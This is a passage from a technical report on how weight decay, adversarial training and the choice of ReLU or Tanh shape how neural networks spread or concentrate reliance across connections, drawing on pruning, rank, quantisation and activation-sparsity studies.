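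Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, explain why decay lowers the rank. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example has a rank of at most 1, so a batch of B examples adds at most B to the rank. Decay steadily erases old updates, and the weights come to consist mainly of recent ones. If each step removes a fraction δ of the weights and their overall size settles, the matrix ends up within a relative error ε of one whose rank is at most

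r = B · ln(2/ε) / δ

Galanti and colleagues tested the bound on a network with layers of 10,000 neurons, using B = 6 and δ = 0.0016. For ε = 0.3 the formula gives about 7,100, which is below the layer's width but still high. With batches of 128 and a δ of 0.00005, as in the SGD example above, it gives nearly five million, so the bound is uninformative at ordinary settings.

The experiments are more informative than the bound. In ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, stronger decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the average rank. Without decay, batch size hardly affected the rank. Other architectures showed similar patterns. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also finds that stronger decay lowers the rank, and that the weights collapse completely when the decay is too strong.

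None of this establishes that the networks relied on fewer connections, because a lower rank can go with either more or less concentration. If all 10,000 weights in a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs are equal, its rank is 1, the lowest possible, but it relies on all its connections equally. A layer that copies each input to its own output uses only 100 connections, but its rank is 100, the highest possible. Rank and the number of connections do fall together when whole neurons disappear, as in the work of Mehta and colleagues.

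### Attention layers in language models

Language models contain pairs of weight matrices that are multiplied together with no activation function between them. One pair (query and key) determines how strongly each position in a text draws on every other position, and another (value and projection) determines what information moves. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that an L2 penalty on both matrices of such a pair has the same local minima as a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product. For a product of rank 1, that sum is the |a|‖w‖ derived above. They also show that the two penalties become equal exponentially fast in an idealised form of training, so the effect does not require training to finish.

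To test this, they trained models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens (pieces of text) with AdamW and varied the decay in the attention layers separately. More decay clearly lowered the ranks. With decay in the other layers held at 0.25, perplexity was 11.63 with no decay in the attention layers, 11.52 with 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Some loss of rank therefore seems harmless or even useful, though the differences are small.

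Weight decay reduces rank less in larger and newer models. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. At the default decay of 0.1, the products of the attention matrices kept nearly their full rank. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query-key product but left the value-projection product close to full rank. In Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-projection product stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and then collapsed, along with performance.

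Ordinary weight decay has therefore probably not reduced modern attention layers to a few patterns, but that could change if developers use stronger decay. Han, Bordt and colleagues found that models learned new tasks better when their original training had used a decay above 0.1. The best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for one trained on 140.

### Pruning and quantising language models

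No published study seems to have trained language models with different amounts of weight decay and then pruned them, so the effect on their pruning curves is unknown. Pruning results for existing models do show that decay does not guarantee that a weight's magnitude is a good measure of its importance. Kobayashi and colleagues note that LLaMA 2 was trained with a weight decay of 0.1. *AWP* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2 has a perplexity of 14.89 after half the weights are pruned by magnitude, and about 4,000 after 60% are pruned.

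*Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026) reports similar problems in later models. After 50% magnitude pruning, perplexity was 311 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. It was 19 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 but 734 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

Weight decay may worsen a known weakness of magnitude pruning, which ignores the size of each connection's input. A connection whose input is 100 needs a weight of only 0.01 to contribute 1, and a weight that small adds almost nothing to the L2 penalty. Decay may therefore encourage a model to rely on the small weights that magnitude pruning removes first. Nobody has shown that this happens, but it would explain why magnitude pruning can fail so badly in models trained with decay.

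There is more evidence about quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. When quantisation also covers the values passing through the network, a few extreme ones make it harder because the available steps have to span a wider range. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) argued that such outliers result from particular training methods rather than from model size alone. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, credit that work with showing that weight decay can control them.

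Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained their own small language models with different amounts of weight decay. Among models that performed about equally well at full precision, those with stronger decay lost less performance when quantised to 3 or 4 bits per weight. The learning rate had a larger effect, and higher rates gave smaller errors. Quantisation changes nearly all the weights a little, whereas pruning removes some entirely, so a model that tolerates quantisation may still depend heavily on a few connections.

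Decay does not always prevent outliers. *S2D* (2026) finds that outliers in large vision models trained with AdamW grow with longer training, and traces them to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. AdamW normally includes weight decay, so if these runs used it, the decay was not enough to stop the growth. The two-layer formula suggests this is because decay subtracts the same amount from every pattern, which can eliminate the weak ones but leaves the strongest with a larger share of the total.

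### When decay concentrates reliance

Weight decay is most likely to concentrate reliance on fewer neurons or filters when a ReLU network has many more neurons than its task requires and is trained using Adam with an L2 penalty. Within each neuron that keeps working, and wherever several inputs carry the same information, the penalty spreads reliance more evenly over more connections.

The theory is clear on both points, but researchers have directly measured only the loss of filters. For large language models trained with the usual AdamW settings, there is no good evidence of a shift in either direction.

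Sometimes decay changes only how well weight magnitude ranks connections by importance, because it rebalances the weights on either side of a ReLU or shrinks weights that the network was not using anyway. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation, one can test for rebalancing by taking the network trained without decay, rescaling every hidden neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, and pruning the network by magnitude again. If its pruning curve now matches that of the network trained with decay, the apparent concentration came from the scaling of the weights. If a gap remains, the single-deletion test described earlier can help to show whether reliance has changed.

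## What adversarial training does

Unlike weight decay, which acts on the weights directly, adversarial training acts on them through the inputs. It favours weights that give an attacker little to exploit, and which weights those are depends on how researchers limit the attacker's changes. Under the usual limit, adversarial training makes a network's output depend on fewer inputs. The evidence on internal connections is indirect, but it leans towards the network relying on more of them.

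### The worst change to a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes w · x + b, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, and chooses between the labels +1 and −1 by the sign of the result. If y is the correct label, the margin is

margin = y(w · x + b)

A positive margin means a correct answer. An attacker who adds a change δ to the input changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ). If no input may change by more than ε, the attacker does the most damage by moving every input by the full ε, in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each input then takes away ε|wᵢ|, and the margin falls by

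ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

Suppose one classifier puts a weight of 1 on a single strong input, whose value is always y. Another puts a weight of 0.1 on each of a hundred weak inputs, whose values are always 0.1y. Both biases are 0.

| | One weight of 1 | A hundred weights of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin without an attack | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute weights, ‖w‖₁ | 1 | 10 |
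| Margin when each input may change by 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Margin when the whole change may have a length of 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Weight decay penalizes both classifiers equally. The attack on individual inputs reduces the first classifier's margin by 0.05 and the second's by 0.5. With ε = 0.1, it would reduce the second's margin to zero.

This preference for a single weight depends on the inputs having different strengths. If the hundred inputs were each as strong as the single one, the hundred weights would give a margin of 10, and the attack would remove 5% of either classifier's margin. In the earlier example, where two connections carry inputs of 3 and 1 and must contribute a total of 1, weight decay gave weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Minimizing ‖w‖₁ instead gives weights of 1/3 and 0, so the weaker input is no longer used.

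The last row of the table limits the Euclidean length of the change, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), instead of the change to each input separately. The attacker's best choice is a change proportional to the weights, which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. Weight decay penalises the square of the same norm, so training against this attack again gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1. In a linear classifier, the type of attack therefore determines whether adversarial training concentrates the weights or spreads them.

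### Why weak inputs drop out

The penalty on ‖w‖₁ differs from an ordinary L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. As Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) show in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, the adversarial loss is

g(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)

where g is the ordinary loss, written as a function of minus the margin. Because the penalty sits inside the loss, its pull fades on examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin even under attack.

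The same work also analyses a single training step. Let a be the average of y · xᵢ, which measures how strongly an input goes with the label, and assume that this input is independent of the others once the label is known. If the weight has the sign that matches the label, its average push away from zero is at most

g′ · (a − ε)

where g′ is the average slope of the loss and the learning rate is 1. A weak input with a = 0.1 may keep its weight when ε is 0.05, but at ε = 0.15 the weight shrinks on average. Unlike the pull of weight decay, this one does not fade as the weight becomes small, so it can bring the weight all the way to zero.

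The result describes the average direction of one training step. Chalasani and colleagues studied a single step because the final weights are much harder to analyse.

### From weights to input gradients

In a deep network, which has no single weight for each input, the input gradient plays that role. It measures how fast the output or loss changes as each input value changes, and for a linear classifier's output it is w. If ε is small, an attack that can change each input value by up to ε raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the loss's input gradient. Adversarial training should therefore favour gradients in which most entries are close to zero.

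Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turn this rough argument into a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. Their training objective has three parts:

1. the ordinary loss
2. the average amount by which an attacker can push the output towards the wrong label
3. the usual L2 penalty, with strength λ.

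They let the number of training examples and neurons grow while ε and λ shrink. The solutions then approach a classifier f that has the lowest possible loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α · [f]

Strictly, the proof covers only a subsequence of the solutions. The term [f] is the smallest L2 penalty among networks of this kind, of any width, that compute f, and α is the limit of λ/ε. If the attack's perturbations are limited by Euclidean length, ‖∇f(x)‖₂ replaces ‖∇f(x)‖₁ and the preference for sparse gradients disappears.

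The theorem requires that the loss change no faster than some fixed rate, that the data can fall anywhere in the input region, that training come very close to the best solution, and that ε shrink slowly enough. With n examples and n neurons, ε = λ = n^(−1/3) is one valid choice. Lunk and colleagues expect similar results for more classes and some deeper networks, but have not proved them. Their objective matches the original form of adversarial training only for special losses.

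The theorem describes a choice among equally good classifiers, so it matters only when more than one classifier is best. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, has at most one best function under these conditions. The sparse gradients that researchers see with cross-entropy therefore probably arise because ε is fixed rather than vanishingly small, so training trades some accuracy for a smaller penalty.

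In a two-dimensional experiment, Lunk and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a distribution in which both labels were equally likely inside a central square, so the data did not determine where the boundary between the classes should run there. Standard training produced a tangled boundary. Adversarial training with attacks limited in each coordinate produced a boundary with parts parallel to the axes, where the output depended on one coordinate at a time. When attacks were instead limited in Euclidean length, the boundary was roughly diagonal, so the output depended on both coordinates.

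### How sparse the gradients become

Chalasani and colleagues had measured the effect in trained classifiers several years earlier. They used integrated gradients, a method that multiplies each input's difference from a neutral baseline by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the input. For every test example, they calculated the Gini coefficient of the absolute values of these products. The table shows each method's average increase in this coefficient and its drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with standard training.

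| Dataset | Type of model | Gini gain, adversarial training | Gini gain, L1 penalty on weights | Accuracy lost, adversarial | Accuracy lost, L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.06 | 0.008 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.57 | 1.51 |
| Mushroom | logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
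| Spambase | logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Adversarial training and the L1 penalty have nearly the same effect in logistic regression, where sparse weights directly produce sparse attributions. In the convolutional networks, the L1 penalty makes attributions sparser by far less than adversarial training does. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the sparse attributions of deep networks do not necessarily come from sparse weights.

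Lunk and colleagues use the Hoyer measure, which for a gradient v with d entries is

(√d − ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1)

The sparsity measure is 0 when all entries of the gradient have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change the measure. This matters because adversarial training also makes gradients smaller overall, so counting the entries below a fixed threshold exaggerates the change in sparsity.

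They trained networks with 4,096 hidden neurons to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10 images. The Hoyer measure of the gradients was about 0.12 after standard training, with or without weight decay, and 0.20 after adversarial training. This is a large relative increase, but the gradients were still far from sparse. Each gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each colour value in the image. It would score 0.12 if about 2,390 entries were equal and the rest were zero, and 0.20 if about 1,980 were equal and the rest were zero. Random numbers from a normal distribution would score about 0.21, slightly more than the adversarially trained network.

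Larger values of ε also went with sparser gradients in deeper networks, both in ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 (five runs per setting) and in ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. In the ResNet50 networks, most gradient entries were very small, but few were exactly zero.

The best evidence about the cause comes from two control experiments on ResNet18. Changing the strength of weight decay had little effect on the Hoyer measure. Adversarial training with a limit on Euclidean length made the networks more robust and their gradients smaller, but left the measure about the same or slightly lower. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) cites a related finding that networks trained against attacks on individual inputs were better at identifying unimportant features, while those trained with the Euclidean limit were better at emphasising important ones.

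Together, the theory, measurements and controls make a good case that adversarial training with a limit on each input concentrates the network's dependence on fewer inputs. But the effect is moderate, and a different limit can remove it.

### Fewer inputs can mean more connections

A network can depend on few inputs and still rely on many connections. Suppose one network sends a single input through 1,000 hidden neurons that contribute equally to the output. Its input gradient has only one nonzero entry, but it uses 2,000 connections. Another network that sends 100 inputs through one hidden neuron depends on 100 times as many inputs but uses only 101 connections.

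The penalty on input gradients depends only on the function a network computes. The two toy networks at the beginning of this report compute the same function, so the penalty cannot favour one over the other.

Sparse gradients do not guarantee that the first layer has unnecessary connections. A pixel that does not matter for one image may matter for another, and a convolutional network uses the same weights at every position. To find out what adversarial training does to the connections, researchers have to measure them directly. Most of the available measurements come from attempts to make robust networks smaller.

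### The cost of sparsity

In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared sparse and full networks after standard and adversarial training. They trained small VGG networks with about 460,000 parameters from scratch at different levels of sparsity. With 75% of the connections missing, the networks given standard training kept 92% of the full network's clean accuracy. The adversarially trained networks kept 74% of the full network's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and 79% at ε = 2/255. Larger networks lost less accuracy, but their robust accuracy still fell faster than their clean accuracy.

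They also trained VGG16, with 15.3 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and compared three ways to reduce its connections. The first trains a sparse network from the start. The second deletes the smallest weights of the full network and retrains the rest. The third, their own method, gives each connection a score, initially proportional to its weight, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent on the adversarial loss. It then deletes the lowest-scoring connections and retrains the others. The table gives clean accuracy (%) and robust accuracy (%) under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The full network reached 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

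| Connections removed | Sparse from the start | Deleted by magnitude | Deleted by learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7 / 45.6 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 80.5 / 49.5 |
| 95% | 71.5 / 42.3 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 78.9 / 48.7 |
| 99% | 34.4 / 24.6 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 73.2 / 41.7 |

Much of the apparent loss in accuracy from sparsity thus depends on how one chooses which connections to keep. With learned scores, removing 90% of the network's connections lowered robust accuracy by 2.4 points. Pruning by these scores kept some small weights and removed some large ones, so magnitude was again an imperfect guide to a connection's importance.

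Comparing the robust accuracy of one network with the clean accuracy of another is not quite fair, because classifying attacked images is a harder task. Results from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, allow a comparison of clean accuracy under both kinds of training. They made a ResNet18 narrower by the same factor in every layer and trained it on CIFAR-10 from scratch, using ε = 8/255 and ten steps of PGD for adversarial training:

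| Width of the network | Standard training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, clean accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94.8% | 82.7% | 49.3% |
| One quarter | 91.9% | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| One sixteenth | 84.2% | 57.2% | 34.4% |

When width is cut to one sixteenth, the standard network loses 11% of its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained network loses 31%. Adversarial training therefore needs more capacity even to classify ordinary images well. This is evidence about how large a network needs to be during training, and the finished network may use only part of that capacity.

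### Capacity for training and capacity for the task

Ye and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, using both standard training and adversarial training with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of PGD. The narrowest network reached 98.25% clean accuracy after standard training, but only 11.35% after adversarial training, both with and without an attack. The digit 1 makes up 11.35% of the test set, so the network was probably giving the same answer for every image. A network twice as wide failed in the same way. After adversarial training, a network four times as wide as the narrowest, with roughly fifteen times as many weights, reached 98.15% clean accuracy and 91.38% accuracy under attack.

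The narrowest network is nevertheless large enough for the task. Ye and colleagues started with a network four times as wide and removed whole filters during adversarial training until it had the same shape as the narrowest one. It reached 96.22% clean accuracy and 89.41% robust accuracy. When they started with a network eight times as wide, the accuracies were 97.31% and 92.16%.

The small network could therefore represent a robust classifier, but training from scratch rarely found one. The researchers tried seven ways of choosing the starting weights and three optimisers, with ten runs for each combination. Every run failed in 19 of the 21 combinations, and one of the other two succeeded only once. Extra connections seem to help the training algorithm get past an early obstacle, after which most of them can be removed.

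On CIFAR-10, reducing the full ResNet18 to one sixteenth of its width during training gave 64.2% clean and 38.0% robust accuracy. This was better than training the narrow network from scratch, but still far below the full network. For harder tasks, robustness probably requires more connections in the finished network as well as during training.

### Claims that sparsity improves robustness

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, argue the opposite, that sparser weights make a network more robust. Their theoretical argument starts from a known guarantee that no change to the input smaller than the margin divided by L can alter the predicted class, where L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change near that input. They prove that L is at most a product of the norms of the weight matrices, so smaller weights mean a smaller upper bound on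 L.

That bound is weak support for the claim. Halving all the weights of a ReLU network without biases halves the output once per layer. The margin and L shrink by the same factor, so the guaranteed distance stays the same. Wang and colleagues also apply the bound to the number of nonzero weights, which corresponds to a norm the theorem does not cover.

Their experiments are more informative. They adversarially trained several networks, pruned each in one step and adversarially trained it again. They removed the smallest weights, either the same fraction from every layer or the smallest across the whole network. All attacks used PGD with ε = 8/255, taking 10 steps in training and 100 in testing. The table gives robust accuracy (%). Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

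| Network and dataset | Unpruned | 90% removed, equal shares | 90% removed, single ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 49.4 | 46.8 | 47.1 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 44.7 | 42.0 | 44.4 |
| DenseNet-BC, CIFAR-10 | 44.3 | 36.7 | 36.9 |
| ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 14.4 | 16.1 | 17.3 |
| DenseNet121, Tiny-ImageNet | 19.7 | 18.8 | 18.7 |

They also removed 30% and 60%, and tried two methods that remove whole filters or channels. Across all methods and levels, only 4 of the 31 pruned CIFAR-10 networks had higher robust accuracy than the unpruned one, by at most about half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, 14 of the 19 pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than the unpruned one. Pruning often does little harm and sometimes helps, but these results do not show that sparsity improves robustness in general.

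Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) make a narrower claim about sparse training in *Sparsity Winning Twice*. One of their methods deletes the smallest weights early in a standard training run, once that set has mostly stopped changing, and then trains the remaining network adversarially. Another starts with a random set of connections. At regular intervals, it removes those with the smallest weights and adds the same number of missing connections, choosing those with the largest gradients.

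They tested ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 8/255, with sparsity of up to 90% on CIFAR-10. They report that the sparse networks had up to 0.60% higher robust accuracy and up to 0.90% higher clean accuracy than full networks. The larger benefit was that sparsity reduced overfitting, to which adversarial training is especially prone, by narrowing the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images.

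### Why the results differ

The evidence does not support weak attacks as the explanation for these results. PGD might fail against a sparse network because its gradients are uninformative, even if the network is not robust. But Sehwag and colleagues repeated their test with AutoAttack, which includes some attacks that need no gradients, and robust accuracy fell by less than four points both for the full VGG16 and for a version with 95% of its connections removed. Chen and colleagues also used AutoAttack, and Wang and colleagues used 100 steps of PGD, which is a fairly demanding test.

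Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between pruning a network after training and training a sparse one. Sehwag and colleagues got their worst results when they trained sparse networks from the start. Chen and colleagues got good results with sparse training, but they either took their connections from an earlier training run or kept revising them. A sparse network seems to train well if something guides the choice of connections.

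Robust accuracy also depends on how pruning divides the deletions between layers. When Wang and colleagues removed 90% of VGG16, they lost 2.7 points of robust accuracy by taking equal shares from every layer, but only 0.3 by using a single ranking across all layers. Sehwag and colleagues and Ye and colleagues both took equal shares, which may have made sparsity look more harmful than it has to be.

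The remaining differences probably arise because smaller networks have fewer connections to spare. DenseNet-BC, by far the smallest network in the table above, lost more than seven points. Sehwag and colleagues removed 90% of the connections in a very wide residual network, and it lost only 0.3 points.

When pruning helps, it may do so by reducing overfitting, since a network that fits its training images too closely can benefit from losing capacity. Sehwag and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on 500,000 extra images, which would have left less overfitting for pruning to correct. In one of their networks trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, removing 90% of the connections raised robust accuracy from 60.1% to 62.8%.

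### Pruning without retraining

All these networks kept training after they lost connections, so the results are only indirect evidence of what the full networks relied on. Ye and colleagues also removed filters from adversarially trained ResNet18 networks without retraining them. In almost every case, both clean and robust accuracy fell to 10%, the same as random guessing.

This is one of the few direct tests, but it is crude because the researchers removed at least half the filters in every layer at once. They also report no matching test on networks with standard training, and those networks might have failed too. Tan and colleagues removed individual weights and found that clean accuracy held until many were gone, but their networks had trained only against a much smaller perturbation limit of 2/255.

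Deleting connections can also give a network abilities it lacked. Sehwag and colleagues took a VGG16 with standard training, whose robust accuracy was 0%, and searched for the half of its connections that would work best under attack. The half they found reached 43.5% with its weights unchanged. In an adversarially trained VGG16, they found a half that raised clean accuracy from 82.7% to 94.1%. Because the search is itself a form of training, these results don't show which connections the full networks relied on. They do show that some connections counteract others, so a network can have low accuracy even if many of its connections could support higher accuracy.

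### Weight sizes early and late in training

At the start of training, the signs of the weights are unrelated to the labels. In the linear case, the weights that point the wrong way roughly cancel those that point the right way, and the average strength a in g′ · (a − ε) is close to zero. The expression is then approximately −g′ε, so adversarial training shrinks the weights on average.

Mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks through the statistics of their random weights, predicts a similar early shrinkage in deep networks. The prediction holds only while the weights still behave like random draws, and reliance on particular connections develops later, as training gives them different roles. The theory also describes the overall spread of the weights, which can shrink without changing any weight's share of the total if all the weights shrink by the same factor, so early shrinkage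 is not evidence that weight is concentrating in fewer connections.

In VGG-16 networks of three sizes trained on CIFAR images, Ye and colleagues found fewer weights near zero after adversarial training than after standard training. This may be because attacked images keep the loss higher, so more weights receive updates large enough to offset weight decay. But these networks used batch normalisation, so the sizes of their weights are weak evidence of which connections they rely on.

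### Whether concentration carries over to connections

Adversarial training most likely makes a network rely on more of its internal connections, or at least leaves fewer that it can do without. Making a network narrow or sparse hurts its performance more under adversarial training, and adversarially trained networks have fewer weights near zero. Both findings suggest wider reliance, but neither measures it directly, and the difference may be small in networks with much more capacity than they need.

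Comparing the two types of attack would give a more direct answer. One could train the same architecture three times, once in the standard way, once against attacks limited in each input, and once against attacks limited in Euclidean length, with limits that give the two robust networks similar accuracy. Single deletions and pruning without retraining would then show how each network distributes its reliance across connections. If both robust networks differed from the standard one in the same way, sparser input gradients would not explain the difference, because only one of the two should have them. The cause would instead be robustness or the demands of adversarial training. If the robust networks differed from each other, the concentration on fewer inputs might also be affecting how the network relies on its internal connections.

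## What changing ReLU to Tanh does

A ReLU network uses different connections for different inputs, because every neuron whose weighted sum is negative outputs zero. In a Tanh network, nearly every neuron has a nonzero output on every input, although many of these outputs hardly change when the neuron's input does. Switching from ReLU to Tanh therefore tends to spread reliance over more connections for any single input. The effect over a whole dataset is less certain, because few researchers have pruned comparable networks with both functions, and their pruning methods may have put Tanh at a disadvantage.

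### Signal and gradient

The activation function σ affects how a neuron's weights learn as well as what it sends. For an incoming weight w that carries the value x, and an outgoing weight a, the gradients are

∂L/∂w = g · σ′(z) · x

∂L/∂a = h · σ(z)

Here z is the neuron's weighted sum, σ′ is the slope of the activation function, g is the rate at which the loss changes with the neuron's output, and h is the rate at which the loss changes with the receiving neuron's weighted sum.

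When a ReLU neuron is inactive on a training example, that example changes neither the neuron's incoming weights nor its outgoing weights. When a Tanh neuron is saturated, the example barely changes its incoming weights but still changes its outgoing weights.

### Four units on two inputs

Suppose a hidden layer has four units with biases of 0. Each has one connection from each of two input values, x₁ and x₂, and one connection of weight 1 to the output, which makes 12 connections in all. For input A, x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1:

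| Unit | Weights from x₁ and x₂ | Weighted sum | ReLU output | Tanh output | Tanh slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and −1 | 5 | 5 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | −1 and 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.9993 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −1 and −1 | −4 | 0 | −0.9993 | 0.001 |

Input B has the same values in reverse order, so units 1 and 2 swap their sums and outputs, while units 3 and 4 keep theirs. In the next table, a connection counts as in use if deleting it changes the network's output by more than 0.01.

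| Unit | ReLU, input A | ReLU, input B | Tanh, input A | Tanh, input B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all three | from x₂ | from x₁, to output | all three |
| 2 | from x₁ | all three | all three | from x₂, to output |
| 3 | all three | all three | from x₁, to output | from x₂, to output |
| 4 | none | none | from x₁, to output | from x₂, to output |
| Connections in use | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

Over both inputs together, the ReLU network uses 9 connections and the Tanh network uses all 12.

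With ReLU, unit 2 outputs zero on input A, but its connection from x₁ still affects that output. The connection contributes −3, which keeps the unit's sum below zero. Without it, the sum would be 2 and the unit would be active. Scores that discount every connection of an inactive neuron, such as neural curvature, miss connections like this one.

The activation function also affects which units carry a small change in the input to the output. With ReLU, a small change to input A reaches the output through units 1 and 3. With Tanh, it passes almost entirely through unit 2, which has the weakest output of the four. Activation-based and gradient-based scores can therefore disagree sharply in a Tanh network.

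### One input and a whole dataset

A network can use few of its connections for each input but nearly all of them over a dataset. Suppose each ReLU unit is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other units. The share of units that are active at least once in n inputs is then

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each input activated an independent random 5% of units, about 40% of units would be active at least once over 10 inputs, and 99.4% over 100. If every input activated the same 5%, the share would stay at 5% for any number of inputs. Both networks would have the same percentage of zeros on each input, but only the second could lose 95% of its units without any change in its output.

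Pruning removes a connection for all inputs at once, so a pruning curve measures reliance over a dataset. A ReLU network can therefore appear to rely on many connections even if each input uses only a small part of the network.

The calibration set also matters more with ReLU. With only ten examples, 60% of the units in the first network would look unused. This problem is smaller in convolutional networks, which apply each weight at many positions in an image, but the calibration set may still miss rare features.

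### Dead units

With ReLU, some units output zero on every input. Unit 4 would be dead in this way if A and B were the whole dataset. The survey *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) calls this "the dying ReLU problem" and gives Leaky ReLU as a remedy.

A dead unit's gradients are all zero, so the examples no longer train its weights, though weight decay continues to shrink them. The unit can recover only if its inputs from earlier layers change. Dead units concentrate the network's reliance across the dataset on the remaining connections, since their own are useless.

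A training step that is too large can kill a unit. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, raised a single unit's learning rate for part of training and found that the unit most likely stayed dead for the rest of the run.

Evci counts a unit as dead if replacing its output with its average over the data barely raises the loss. This definition also works for Tanh. With Tanh, unit 4 in the example always outputs −0.9993. Deleting its outgoing connection changes the network's output by almost 1, so the network seems to rely on that connection. But the unit's output doesn't depend on the input, so a constant added to the network's output could replace it. Setting weights to zero can therefore exaggerate how many connections a Tanh network needs, unless the test also corrects the biases.

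### Activation sparsity in language models

Most recent measurements of silent neurons come from language models. They concern activation sparsity, the share of a layer's outputs that are zero or near zero for a given input. This differs from the share of connections that one could remove permanently.

*BitSparse* (2026) reports measurements for two models that use the square of ReLU, which is zero for the same sums as ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, about 50% of the activations in the feed-forward layers were zero at the start of training, as expected when random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely. This share rose rapidly to 82%. In Nemotron-H-8B, a fully trained model with eight billion parameters, the average was 92.73%, and the lowest average for any of 256 batches was 91.76%. The amount of sparsity in this model is therefore very steady across batches,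 but these figures do not show whether the same neurons output zero each time.

Another experiment suggests that some ReLU neurons are dead. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that 94.8% of activations were zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with ReLU. Many neurons in this model had incoming weights less than a thousandth of the average size, and the paper identifies them as dead. If half the neurons were dead, for example, the rest would be active 10.4% of the time on average, rather than 5.2%. Weight decay would produce such tiny weights in neurons that no longer receive gradients, but the measurement does not establish the cause.

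The same work also changed the activation function late in training. The original function was SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

At z = −5 it gives −0.03, so its output is close to zero for strongly negative sums but almost never exactly zero. After fine-tuning with ReLU instead, 79.9% of the activations were zero, so much of the sparsity appears even when the model isn't trained with ReLU from the start. Switching this way made the model uncompetitive, but randomly alternating between the two functions during training gave both high sparsity and competitive performance.

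Most current models use SwiGLU, in which one set of weights computes values and another set, followed by SiLU, computes a gate that multiplies them. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among its examples. Switching from ReLU seems to have improved performance only slightly. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens reached the same loss with ReLU and SiLU, and those with SiLU were slightly more accurate on test tasks.

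When activations aren't exactly zero, researchers have to test how many small ones a model can do without. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction p of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p is 0.8, only the first two are kept. Three of the five become zero, so the sparsity is 60%. The researchers define a model's critical sparsity as the highest sparsity at which it keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

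In Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5, tested without retraining, critical sparsity tended to rise with model size and varied considerably between tasks. The products of values and gates tolerated more zeros than the other activations in the feed-forward layers did. Because the activations to zero are selected separately for each input, these results are good evidence that, even without ReLU, a network relies mainly on a subset of its activations for any given input. They do not show that the same neurons could be deleted for all inputs.

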